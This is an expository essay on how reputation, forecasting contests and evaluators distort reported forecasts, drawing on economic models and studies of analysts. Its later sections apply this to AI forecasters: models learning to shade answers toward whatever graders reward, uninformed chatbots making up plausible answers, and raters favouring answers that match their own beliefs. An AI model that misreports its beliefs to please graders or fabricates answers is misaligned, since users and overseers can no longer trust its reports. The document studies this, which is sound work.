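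Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, reach a similar conclusion with a different kind of signal. No matter how many messages are available to them, experts send at most two distinct ones, which can convey the direction of their information but not its strength. Later forecasters who learn only that earlier ones leaned upward cannot combine everyone's evidence properly, and a public forecast that pools such reports will contain less information than its contributors had.

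Bias returns if forecasters care about something besides reputation. Marinovic and colleagues study forecasters who want both a good reputation and a prize for coming closest to the outcome. A contest alone leads forecasters to exaggerate, which works against the pull of reputation toward the prior. In the growth example, the two incentives cancel and forecasts are honest when reputation makes up one fifth of the forecaster's objective. At one third, the report falls to about 2.73%, and the evaluator can still infer the signal from it. At one half, reports no longer reveal the exact signal and can convey only coarse information.

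Ottaviani and Sørensen illustrate the general problem with a 1995 story from *The Economist*, which reported that a group of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting key economic variables. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the dustmen presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect. The story is weak evidence because it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

### Why checking the outcome is not enough

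In these models, a less accurate forecast can earn a better reputation even though the evaluator always sees the outcome. Suppose growth turns out to be exactly 3%. A forecaster who reported 3% made no error, but an evaluator who expects honesty infers that the forecaster's signal was 4%, a percentage point too high. If a colleague reported 2.5%, the evaluator infers a signal of 3% and concludes that the colleague had perfect information, although the forecast missed by half a point.

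A strictly proper score cannot produce this reversal on average, because it fixes the reward for every combination of report and outcome before anyone forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that honesty is also optimal in their model if the evaluator either commits in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors or naively treats the report as if it were the signal.

Such a commitment is hard to keep. A client deciding whether to rehire an analyst wants to know how good the analyst's information is, and two analysts with the same error may have contributed very different amounts of information. Once the forecasts are in, the client has good reason to consider more than the score.

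*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about what an agent did from information about the consequences. Clients of an investment fund, for example, might see its returns, its individual trades, or both. Prat shows that clients can be worse off if they see the trades, because a manager who knows they are watching has an incentive to trade the way people expect an able manager to trade, even when the manager's private information favors a different trade.

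An evaluator who saw only the size of each error, and never the forecasts, could not use a forecast to infer what the forecaster knew. The forecaster in the growth example would then do best by reporting 3%, the report most likely to produce a small error. A leaderboard that publishes only average scores comes closer to this arrangement than a client who reads every forecast beside the market price.

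### When outcomes arrive late or never

Observing outcomes reduces shading toward the prior but doesn't eliminate it. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody could observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report the prior.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains why news outlets slant their reports toward their audience's prior. Readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality rate it more highly when its reports match what they already believe.

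A simplified version shows how much it matters whether readers can see outcomes. Suppose readers think a columnist is equally likely to have excellent sources, which are always right, or worthless ones, which are right half the time. The columnist doesn't know which. Readers give a budget bill a 30% chance of passing. If the columnist predicts that the bill will fail, readers raise the probability that the sources are excellent from 50% to 58%. If the columnist predicts that it will pass, they lower it to 38%. The readers are reasoning correctly, since excellent sources would point to failure 70% of the time and worthless ones only 50%.

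Now suppose the columnist's sources say that the bill will pass, which makes its passage 56% likely. An honest prediction leads to an average reputation of 38%, whether or not readers will see the outcome. A dishonest prediction of failure leads to 29% if readers are certain to see the outcome and 58% if they never will. Honesty is therefore better for the columnist's reputation only if the chance that readers see the outcome is at least 71%.

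Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where audiences get independent evidence of what happened. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant.

An outcome that arrives after the evaluator has to decide has the same effect on the decision as one the evaluator never sees. A client who reviews a forecasting service every year cannot use the result of a question about landing on Mars by 2030 in a 2027 review, but can immediately see how far the forecast is from the market price.

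Some evaluators have no outcome to check reports against and can only use their own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies workers whose supervisors evaluate them subjectively. In the set-up, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises it, a boss has a rough estimate of a number and pays an employee for a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

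This works reasonably well while the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. In the growth example, an analyst with a signal of 4% expects growth of 3% and therefore expects the boss's estimate to be around 3% too, so the honest forecast is the best guess at both. If the analyst then overhears that the boss's estimate is 1%, the two guesses differ. If the boss's estimate is typically off by two points, it deserves little weight and the honest forecast drops only to about 2.8%, but the analyst earns the most by reporting 1%.

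In Prendergast's model, workers conform to the evaluator's private opinion, which may be far from the public consensus. Prendergast finds that firms may prefer to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that optimally designed contracts can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. An ordinary reward for agreement does not achieve both. ForecastBench's original scoring rule came close to Prendergast's case while a question was open, because it measured each forecast against the crowd's.

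### When able forecasters exaggerate

This changes if forecasters know their own ability. Able forecasters have better signals and give them more weight, so their honest forecasts are usually further from the consensus. An evaluator can then treat that distance as a sign of ability.

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters predict next year's growth. The able forecaster's signals deserve a weight of 50%, and the weak forecaster's deserve 10%. Their honest forecasts have standard deviations around the consensus of 0.71 and 0.32 points, respectively. A forecast one point from the consensus is about 24 times as likely to come from the able forecaster, while one at the consensus is about twice as likely to come from the weak one. If the evaluator expects honesty, both therefore have a reason to exaggerate how far their views differ from the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this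 incentive exists in their normal model even though the evaluator will see the outcome.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who knows their own ability and invests in the same project several times. The market sees the investments but not the project's true value. As Valsecchi explains, the manager overreacts to new information at first, because able managers' decisions vary more. Later the manager becomes reluctant to change course, because a large change would suggest that the earlier decisions rested on poor information. A forecaster who behaved this way would exaggerate at first and later stay close to their own old forecast, whatever the consensus was.

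Valsecchi also describes a 2007 model by Li in which changing a report can be a sign of ability. In this model, able experts' information improves faster between a first and a second report, so consistency may suggest that the expert has learned nothing new.

Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict public information too often, whether it comes from the prior or from advisers. Some won't consult advisers even when the advice is free, because following it would make them look less able. In Effinger and Polborn's *Herding and anti-herding* (2001), two experts speak in turn, and the later one contradicts the earlier one if being the only able expert is valuable enough.

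Competition doesn't always have that effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that caring about relative reputation changes nothing when experts' signals are independent and their rewards are averages over the evaluator's beliefs. Their result does not cover a market where only the expert with the highest reputation is rewarded.

Shading and exaggeration can also appear together. When the outcome is yes or no and experts know their own ability, some clues are too weak to overturn a lopsided prior. Able experts with a clue against the prior report it anyway, even when they still think the expected outcome is more likely, while weaker experts sometimes hide it. Unlike experts who don't know their ability, those who do always communicate some information, however extreme the prior, because the confidence to contradict it is a sign of skill.

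In theory, then, the effect of reputation depends on how well forecasters know their own ability. Those who know little about it should shade their reports toward the prior, and those who know it well may exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that if managers learn about their own ability over time, they should be cautious when young and bold when older, whereas Prendergast and Stole's managers start bold and become cautious.

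### Which premises hold for an AI forecaster

These models apply only when an evaluator forms a belief about the forecaster's ability and the forecaster's reward depends on that belief. A program that computes a Brier score forms no such belief. If a developer trains an AI model only on those scores, the setup matches Ottaviani and Sørensen's case of an evaluator who commits to a rule in advance, and the reputational argument gives no reason to expect the AI model to shade its forecasts toward the prior.

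The argument applies more naturally when a person or another language model grades a forecast before the question resolves. The grader may judge the reasoning, but may also compare the answer with the market price or their own opinion. If the developer uses those grades as a training reward, the model is in much the same position as Prendergast's worker. Customers can create a similar incentive even without training. A company that loses clients whenever its system departs from the market has a reason to instruct the system to stay close to the market, though here the company's reputation is at stake.

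Scharfstein and Stein's assumption about correlated signals fits AI forecasters less well. Able forecasters may well agree because they find the same evidence, but weak ones may also agree because similar training has given them the same errors. If both groups agree equally often, agreement is little evidence of ability, and a rational evaluator has no reason to reward it, though one who doesn't realise this may reward it anyway.

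Few evaluators probably decode signals the way the theory requires, which is also a problem for it. An evaluator who only compares forecasts with outcomes encourages honesty, one who treats closeness to the market as a sign of quality encourages copying, and one who admires bold predictions encourages exaggeration. The 2.5% result in the growth example depends on an evaluator who is sophisticated enough to subtract the prior but still trusts the forecaster.

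A model can shade its reports toward the prior without wanting a good reputation or understanding the evaluator. Suppose it answers the same question several times, with estimates ranging from 2% to 4%, and a grader consistently gives the highest marks to answers near 2.5%. Training makes such answers more likely. Over many questions, the model can learn to shade its estimates in a way that looks like a career-minded economist's strategy, although only the pattern of grades produced the habit.

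## How choosing the best forecaster changes what is reported

A company that needs one forecasting system can run several on the same questions and keep the one with the best average Brier score. Each answer still gets a strictly proper score, but a close second gets no reward. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out that most rewards for forecasting outside the laboratory work this way. Netflix offered $1 million for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings, recruiters hire the winners of contests on the data-science site Kaggle, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster".

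### Beating one rival

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster competing with a rival for the better score believes an event is 80% likely and expects the rival to report 90%. An honest report of 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks is 20% likely. Reporting 91% instead raises the forecaster's estimated chance of winning to 80%, because that report wins whenever the event happens.

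The false report adds only 0.11², or about 0.012, to the expected Brier score. If a client paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), the false report would cost the forecaster $1.21 on average. It also raises the chance of winning by 60 percentage points, so a bonus of little more than $2 for beating the rival would make it worthwhile. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that forecasters who care about both their score and their rank should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. They note that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

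The example assumes that the forecaster learns nothing from the rival's 90% forecast. A forecaster who thought the rival had good information would honestly report a probability closer to 90%.

A report can move toward 0 or 1 without moving away from the consensus. On the budget bill, the market price is 30% and the honest forecast is 40%. If the rival copies the price, any report above 30% wins only if the bill passes, which is 40% likely, while a report of 29% wins if the bill fails, which is 60% likely. The forecaster therefore has the best chance of winning by reporting slightly less than the market price, even though their only private evidence favours the bill passing.

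Real contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US college basketball tournament, built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Landgraf, not the statistical model that produced the probabilities, chose this strategy.

### Why a shared win is worth less

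A forecaster with many rivals benefits from being right when few others are. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters who know only that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster who moves to just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, because the other two share the outcomes above that. If the same forecaster moved to 0 instead, they would win only a quarter of the time.

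Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which a very large number of forecasters have private signals and the closest forecast wins. With so many entrants, a forecaster has to be almost exactly right to win, and must share the prize with everyone else who is. The value of a forecast is therefore the chance that it is right, divided by the density of rivals who would also be right in that case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who used almost the same formula to choose answers.

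In the growth example, the prior is 2%, the signal is 4% and the honest forecast is 3%. If all the rivals are honest, their forecasts cluster near 2%, so many of them will be right at 2% growth and few at 4%. A forecaster who reports 4% instead of 3% is 63% less likely to be exactly right, but would share a win with 78% fewer rivals. The best reply to honest rivals is 4%, which gives the prior no weight.

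Once everyone exaggerates, the forecasts spread out and there is less to gain from going further. Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which each forecaster gives the signal a weight C that satisfies

C²ν = (1 − C)τ,

where ν and τ are again the precisions of the prior and the signal. When the two are equal, C is 0.618 instead of the honest 0.5, and the report is 3.24%. The error regression from earlier would have a slope of about +0.19.

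This reduces accuracy only slightly when signals are good. The expected squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.53, less than the 0.63 that results from shading to please a trusting evaluator. Weak forecasters distort their reports much more. If a signal should get a weight of 10%, the contest raises the weight to 28%, and the expected squared error rises from 0.90 to 1.23. Copying the consensus would give an error of 1.00, so these forecasters publish forecasts worse than the consensus even though they have useful information.

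A reader who knows the equilibrium can still undo the exaggeration, because each signal leads to a different report, unlike in the two-report equilibrium described earlier. Exaggeration can also help a reader who only averages the forecasts, because the average of honest forecasts is too cautious and exaggeration partly corrects this. If signals average 4%, exaggeration raises the average forecast from 3% to 3.24%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others that proves a similar result.

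The Good Judgment Project made a similar correction openly. Sempere and Lawsen quote a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock, which describes raising a pooled forecast of 70% to perhaps 85%. Extreme numbers from a winning team therefore don't prove that anyone misreported.

### Why no fixed rule makes honesty strictly best

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing the winner always makes honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. A deterministic rule picks the winner from the reports and outcomes, without any element of chance.

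The proof is a counting argument. In a contest on one yes-or-no question, with the other forecasters' reports held fixed, any report has one of four results: it always wins, it never wins, it wins only if the event happens, or it wins only if the event doesn't. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must have the same result. Someone who believes one of those probabilities has no reason to report it instead of another with the same result.

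The number of possible patterns of winning and losing grows with the number of questions but stays finite. With m questions there are 2^m possible sets of outcomes, so there are at most 2^(2^m) patterns. That is at most 16 patterns for two questions and 65,536 for four.

The theorem rules out only strict incentives for honesty. A rule that always chose the same person would give nobody a reason to lie or to tell the truth. Witkowski and colleagues get strict incentives with a lottery in which a better score gives a higher chance of being chosen.

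### When the leader shades

The theorem doesn't establish the direction in which forecasters will misreport, and that direction can reverse as the number of questions grows. Suppose a contest covers 100 budget bills with independent outcomes. Every bill has a price of 30% and a room booking, so the honest forecast is always 40%. The only rival copies the price. A forecaster who gives every bill the same probability above 30% wins if the share of bills that pass is closer to that probability than to 30%.

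| Report on every bill | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating the copier, 1 bill | Chance of beating the copier, 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.252 | 60% | 1% |
| 31% | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |
| 35% | 0.243 | 40% | 94% |
| 40% (honest) | 0.240 | 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 40% | 46% |

The honest forecast has the best expected score, but a report of 31% is far more likely to beat the copier. It wins if at least 31 bills pass, while the honest forecast needs at least 36. The forecaster has better information than the copier and can lose only through bad luck, and reporting a number close to the price makes such a loss less likely.

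*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) gives an example of the same effect, in which the best forecaster gains by moving predictions toward the prior. The paper also shows that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are similarly skilled and each is sufficiently unsure what the other will report. It conjectures that, with enough events, the best forecaster wins with high probability in some equilibrium even when the reports are far from what the forecasters believe. In that case, a company could hire the best forecaster based on misleading forecasts.

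A forecaster who expects to lose has the opposite interest. Staying close to a stronger rival's forecasts guarantees a narrow defeat, so the weaker forecaster needs to make riskier forecasts, which could beat the rival but could also fail badly.

### Bets that happened to pay

Choosing by rank can reward such bets even if no forecaster is trying to win. Suppose a developer tests many models and keeps the one with the best score. The ranking doesn't affect any model's answers, but some give forecasts that are more confident than their evidence justifies.

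*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains why this matters when many questions depend on one event. Its example is a system answering questions in September 2024 about politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. A good forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages them. A system that assumes one candidate's victory will do very well if that candidate wins.

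Suppose the election is a toss-up, and every question has an 80% chance of "yes" if the first candidate wins and 20% if the second does. The careful system answers 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A system that assumes the first candidate will win answers 80%. Its expected score is 0.16 if it is right and 0.52 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.34. Suppose a ranking includes the careful system, ten systems that assume the first candidate will win, and ten that assume the second will. With enough questions, the ten that are right about the election will finish above the careful system, which will come eleventh out of 21 whoever wins.

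The developer who keeps the top-scoring system gets one that looks better than it is. Its expected score on questions about the next toss-up election is 0.34, not 0.16. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this effect a winner's curse.

Adding questions about the same election does not help identify the best forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if all the events are copies of one another, no contest rule can reliably find the best forecaster, no matter how many events there are. When events are independent, the top scorer's accuracy gets closer to the best forecaster's as the number of events grows.

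Testing over several separate periods therefore helps, but the benefit can disappear when many forecasters compete. Suppose there are ten periods, each with its own toss-up event and many questions that depend on it. A gambler then has to guess at least eight of the ten events correctly to beat the careful system, and the chance of doing so is about 5.5%. Among 100 gamblers who guess independently, five or six will typically finish ahead of the careful system, and the Metaculus tournament described earlier had 274 bots.

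*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers contests in which many people of varying accuracy forecast about 100 events. The more accurate of any two contestants is likely to score better. But in simulations where the field included very accurate forecasters, the overall winner was unlikely to be one of the most accurate.

These are selection effects, because they change which forecaster gets the job without changing any forecaster's answers. Landgraf acted strategically by changing the submission to win. An experimenter could test whether a language model answers strategically by asking it the same questions with and without telling it about a ranking. Retesting the winner on new, unrelated questions would show how much of its lead came from luck.

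*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says it is unclear whether current language models bet strategically on shared events, partly because their answers to related questions are not very consistent. Whether or not they do, a developer choosing between models has to worry about selection effects.

### Screening out the worst

In the election example, the ten systems that bet on the losing candidate rank last. If the developer removes the ten worst systems instead of keeping only the best, he removes half of the gamblers and always keeps the careful system. He also always keeps a system that copies an accurate market price.

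In this case the screening removes overconfident systems without harming honest ones. It favours conformity when the developer uses the market price as the pass mark and tests only a few questions. Suppose a developer drops any system that scores worse than the price on 20 budget bills with room bookings. The honest forecaster, at 40%, fails if six or fewer bills pass, which happens 25% of the time, while the copier can never fail because its score always equals the price's. The honest forecaster's risk falls to 13% with 100 bills and about 2% with 400. If the developer tests many systems on 20 questions each, it will keep every copier but only three quarters of the honest forecasters.

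A penalty for large misses can push forecasts toward the consensus or away from it, depending on how the evaluator defines a large miss. A client who drops any forecaster that gave 5% or less to an event that then happened encourages answers closer to 50%, which are further from the consensus when the market price is 3%. A client who drops a forecaster the first time its error exceeds the market's encourages copying the market price, because a copied forecast has the same error as the market.

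### An expert, a quack and a judge

Before anyone knows the outcome, developers also have a person or another model compare two answers to the same question and pick the one that seems better informed. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, find that this does not necessarily favour answers close to what the judge already believes, although the theory of reputation suggests that it will.

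This example uses growth figures in place of the abstract units in their model. Growth next year is equally likely to be anything from 1% to 3%. An expert knows the exact figure and a quack knows nothing. Both speakers know who the expert is, but the judge considers each equally likely to be the expert. The speakers each report a number at the same time. The judge has a private estimate, which in this example is off by at most half a percentage point, with every error in that range equally likely. The judge then selects one speaker, hoping to pick the expert. Each speaker wants only to be selected.

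In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert reports the truth and the quack picks a number at random between 1% and 3%. The judge rejects any report more than half a percentage point from the private estimate. If only one report remains, it must be the expert's. If both remain, they are equally likely to be true, and the judge favors the one further from 2%.

That lean toward extreme reports keeps the quack from moving to the middle. A quack who says 2% passes the judge's check half the time, while one who says 3% passes only a quarter of the time, because the private estimate is less likely to be near the end of the range. If the judge settled ties by coin flip, a report of 2% would win 25% of the time and a report of 3% would win 12.5% of the time. The quack would then always report the consensus of 2%, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering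 and identify it with the pull toward the prior in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.

The judge's lean against the middle report exactly offsets that report's advantage. When both reports survive the check, a quack who said 3% wins five times in six, and one who said 2% wins five times in twelve. Either way, the quack's overall chance of winning is about 21%, so the quack gains nothing by moderating the report. The expert has no reason to lie, because a true report always survives the check and a false one might not.

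The judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement would do better, including a longer debate or a selection rule the judge commits to in advance. The lean doesn't reduce the judge's chance of picking the expert because it applies only when the two speakers are equally credible.

The quack panders in some versions of the model, though the expert stays honest in all of them. If growth is more likely to be near 2% than near the ends of its range, the quack may stop making extreme reports. A quack who starts with the better reputation also reports more cautiously. If the judge gives a quack a 60% chance of being the expert, that quack reports only figures between 1.33% and 2.67%, while the less trusted speaker, if a quack, would use the whole range. If the judge's errors follow a smooth curve with no fixed limit, the quack uses every report but favours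 the middle ones.

Hörner and Onuchic apply this to the later stage of chatbot training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers reward the preferred one. The expert becomes a chatbot that has the data it needs, and the quack becomes one that lacks the data but can still write a plausible answer. In their model, comparison is enough to keep the informed chatbot truthful, so only the uninformed one makes up answers. They predict that a chatbot with a strong reputation will make up safer answers than one that users distrust. Researchers could test this by changing the name shown beside an answer.

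### What the judge has to know and do

This judge never sees the outcome, only a noisy estimate of it. If the estimate is off by at most e points, with e no larger than one, the judge finds the expert with probability

1 − e/2 + e²/6.

That is 67% when e is one point, 79% at half a point and 95% at a tenth of a point. With no error, the judge always finds the expert, since a random guess has no chance of matching the exact figure. Ties never arise, so the tie-breaking rule solves a problem that comes from judging before the outcome is known.

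Real forecasters are never certain, so even a known outcome leaves doubt about who was better informed. Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to an expert with a noisy signal and a quack with a blurred version of it. A truthful equilibrium still exists, but a judge using Bayes' rule may not pick the report closest to the outcome. A judge who knew the outcome would compare how likely an expert was to make each report with how likely a quack was to make it, so an unusual report could win despite a larger error. In the contest, too, a forecast is worth more if fewer rivals make it.

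The extension does not cover two speakers with independent signals, because the proof requires the expert to know everything relevant that the quack knows. This seriously limits its use for forecasting, since two AI systems that run separate searches will often each find something the other missed. In training, the two answers may also come from the same model, in which case there may be no better-informed speaker.

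The result also depends on which equilibrium people end up in. Besides the truthful equilibrium, the model has others, including one in which both speakers make meaningless reports and the judge picks at random. In another, the expert says only whether growth will be above or below 2%, much like the two-report equilibrium in Ottaviani and Sørensen's work. The truthful equilibrium is the best of these for the judge, but a training process may not find it.

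The tie-breaking rule is especially fragile because a judge who is indifferent between two answers has no personal reason to favor the extreme one. The judge could flip a coin and do just as well on that question, but doing so habitually would teach uninformed systems to repeat the consensus. Human raters may do worse than flip a coin. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that human preference data favors answers that match the user's beliefs. If raters settle close calls that way, an uninformed system gains even more by telling them what they already think.

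## What studies of professional forecasters found

Economists have tested these theories mostly on company analysts and macroeconomic forecasters. The analysts forecast earnings under their own names, for employers who can fire them. The macroeconomic forecasters predict growth, inflation or interest rates for surveys, only some of which publish who forecast what. There is good evidence that employers punish young analysts for straying from the consensus. But when researchers compare numerical forecasts with outcomes, they find that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus more often than they shade their forecasts toward it, and some of these findings may only be noise.

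### Careers and bold forecasts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied job loss among analysts who forecast company earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as the theory of reputation predicts.

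This supports the theory's premise that evaluators penalize forecasters for departing from the consensus. It doesn't prove that young analysts shade their forecasts toward the consensus. Analysts new to an industry probably have weaker information, and an honest forecaster with weaker information stays closer to the consensus anyway. The employers may also have been right to penalize bold forecasts. Measuring accuracy well takes hundreds of forecasts, so a badly argued bold forecast may show a manager something about the analyst that the error record doesn't yet show.

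A study by Clement and Tse, summarised by Marinovic and colleagues, fits the honest explanation better. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience and worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Their bold forecasts were also more accurate than those that stayed near the consensus. We would expect this if analysts leave the consensus when they know something others don't. However, Clarke and Subramanian found boldness among analysts with the best records and those with the worst. Those with the worst records may have been gambling to catch up.

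Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) found that as macroeconomic forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. It used the annual survey in Business Week, which printed forecasters' names. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, forecasts of growth in gross national product strayed another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of additional experience. That is a noticeable amount compared with the typical standard deviation of forecasts for a given year, which was 0.84 points.

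Better information can't easily explain why established forecasters did worse. Lamont concluded that reputation was a factor, and an established forecaster can presumably survive a bold mistake that would ruin a newcomer. But the same pattern would appear if forecasters grew overconfident with age or kept using an outdated model of the economy.

Some employers also care which side of the consensus a forecast is on. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job, even after controlling for accuracy. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had underwritten (helped sell to investors), career moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. A forecast far above the consensus may therefore be an attempt to please the employer, but a study that measures only distance from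 the consensus would count it as bold.

### Company analysts

Bernhardt and colleagues applied their overshooting test to earnings forecasts and found exaggeration. Chen and Jiang also found it, using the error regression. The exaggeration was larger where analysts had less information, as the theory of contests predicts. Zitzewitz, who studied equity analysts in 2001, instead offered a reputational explanation, using a model in which forecasters know how precise their own information is.

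*Do financial analysts herd* reaches the opposite conclusion with a different test. It relies on a result from game theory that, as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts draw together if each wants to be close to the others and spread out if each wants to stand apart. Using I/B/E/S, a large database of analysts' forecasts, the study finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

The two results could both be correct. The overshooting test measures whether analysts give their own signals too much weight, for whatever reason, while the newer one is meant to detect a particular motive. An analyst who is overconfident but also afraid to disagree with colleagues could overshoot on average and still move closer to the others as their number grew.

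A wide gap between analysts' errors and their disagreement is evidence of herding only if the analysts are well informed. Guedj and Bouchaud found a ratio of error to spread of about 7 for eurozone companies and 40 for their full American sample. Unless late shocks raised the errors, a ratio of 40 among honest analysts would mean that each analyst's signal deserved a weight of less than 0.1%. That is hard to believe, but the same data suggest that analysts did know very little, since their forecasts a year ahead were no more accurate than a guess that earnings wouldn't change.

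Stock recommendations, such as "buy" or "sell", show clearer signs of herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. Investors who expect analysts to drift toward the consensus regardless of what the analysts know would learn little from such a move. However, investors would also react weakly to an honest analyst who was slow, because the price would already reflect the news behind the move.

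The difference between recommendations and earnings forecasts makes sense in theory. A company reports its earnings on a known date, so anyone can then calculate the error in an analyst's forecast. A "buy" recommendation has no set date for judging it and no agreed standard for whether it was right, so clients have little to compare it with except their own opinions and other analysts' recommendations.

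### Forecasts of economic growth

Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 growth forecasts from the Business Week survey, covering 1972 to 2004, to estimate how much weight macroeconomic forecasters give to their own signals. They estimated that forecasters should have given their signals a weight of 13% but gave them 27%. By the formula given earlier, a pure winner-take-all contest would raise the weight to about 32%. The estimated influence of reputation was so small that they could not rule out zero.

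In this model, a forecaster who gives the signal twice its honest weight is no more accurate than one who ignores it.

The researchers acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. It treats each year's growth as independent of the previous year's and assumes that all forecasters start from the same long-run average. When everyone can see a recession coming, forecasts fall together because of shared news, which the model cannot separate from private signals. Overconfidence could also explain the extra weight.

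One reason forecasters may stray from the consensus is to compete for attention. Gemmi and Valchev (2023) point out in *Biased Surveys* that many forecasters work for consulting businesses that compete for customers. They draw on Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), who found that forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus in the kinds of firms that gained most from publicity. Such firms may also differ in methods and resources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity.

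A 1996 study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann is harder to reconcile with a simple theory of reputation. Able forecasters tend to need smaller revisions because their first forecasts are better. Forecasters who wanted to look able would therefore revise too little, and after raising a forecast they would usually still be too low. According to Marinovic and colleagues, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasters who raised their forecasts tended to end up too high. Those who made the largest changes also had the largest errors, so large revisions were a sign of lower ability, but forecasters did not hide it by revising less. They behaved more as if they were overreacting to news than managing their reputations.

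### When noise looks like both herding and exaggeration

Clements ran three kinds of test on the same forecasts of US inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs every quarter. About 150 people had made at least ten forecasts at each horizon, which was enough for Clements to test each person's forecasts separately.

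One test checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later lower their forecasts. By this measure, about 60% of the inflation forecasters herded. In the error regression, about half of the same group did the opposite and exaggerated their differences from the consensus, and the overshooting statistic was above 0.5 for more than 80% of them. Clements adapted the third test from earlier work so that noise would not affect it, and it rarely detected herding or exaggeration.

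Noise can produce both of the first two results. Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate of inflation equals the consensus of 2%, but a random slip leads them to report 2.5%. The next quarter, they report 2%. This move toward the consensus looks like herding in the revision test, and the original slip looks like exaggeration in the error regression, as explained earlier.

Clements counts as noise any difference between forecasters that doesn't make them more accurate, such as a typing error, a fixed personal view about long-run inflation or an idiosyncratic statistical model.

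Clements lists 20 earlier studies of macroeconomic and business forecasters. Nine report exaggeration, six report herding or imitation, and the other five are mixed or fit neither label. Counting published findings this way is risky because eight of the nine studies reporting exaggeration share an author, Jan-Christoph Rülke, so their results are not independent. Also, a test that misclassifies noise as exaggeration will repeat that error on new data.

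Currency forecasts show the same conflict on a larger scale. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts for nine currencies against the US dollar up to December 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. Revision tests indicated herding in 86% of cases when based on the current consensus, but in only 44% when based on an older one that forecasters had certainly been able to see. The error regression showed neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and exaggeration in most of the rest. Uncertainty, on measures ranging from market volatility to geopolitical risk, made little difference to how much forecasters relied on one another.

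### Ignoring what everyone knows

Gemmi and Valchev tried to distinguish forecasters who overreact to all news from those who strategically try to stand out. Forecasters who overreact to all news will overweight both public and private information, while those trying to stand out will overweight private information and underweight public information, because their rivals also have the public information.

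In their model, forecasters minimise

(forecast − outcome)² − λ(forecast − average forecast)².

If λ is zero, forecasters want only to be accurate. If it is negative, they also want to be near the average, and if it is positive, they also want to be far from it.

To test this, Gemmi and Valchev used the same Philadelphia survey and took the previous quarter's consensus as the public information. For each forecast they estimated

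outcome − forecast = a + β₁ × own revision + β₂ × (last consensus − own last forecast) + noise.

The error here is outcome minus forecast, the reverse of the convention used earlier. Both coefficients are zero for an honest forecaster. A negative β₁ means that forecasters revise too far, and a positive β₂ means that they make too little use of the last consensus. For real GDP, β₂ was 0.57. This means that, for a given revision, the error in the new growth forecast was 0.57 points higher for each point by which the last consensus exceeded the forecaster's own last forecast.

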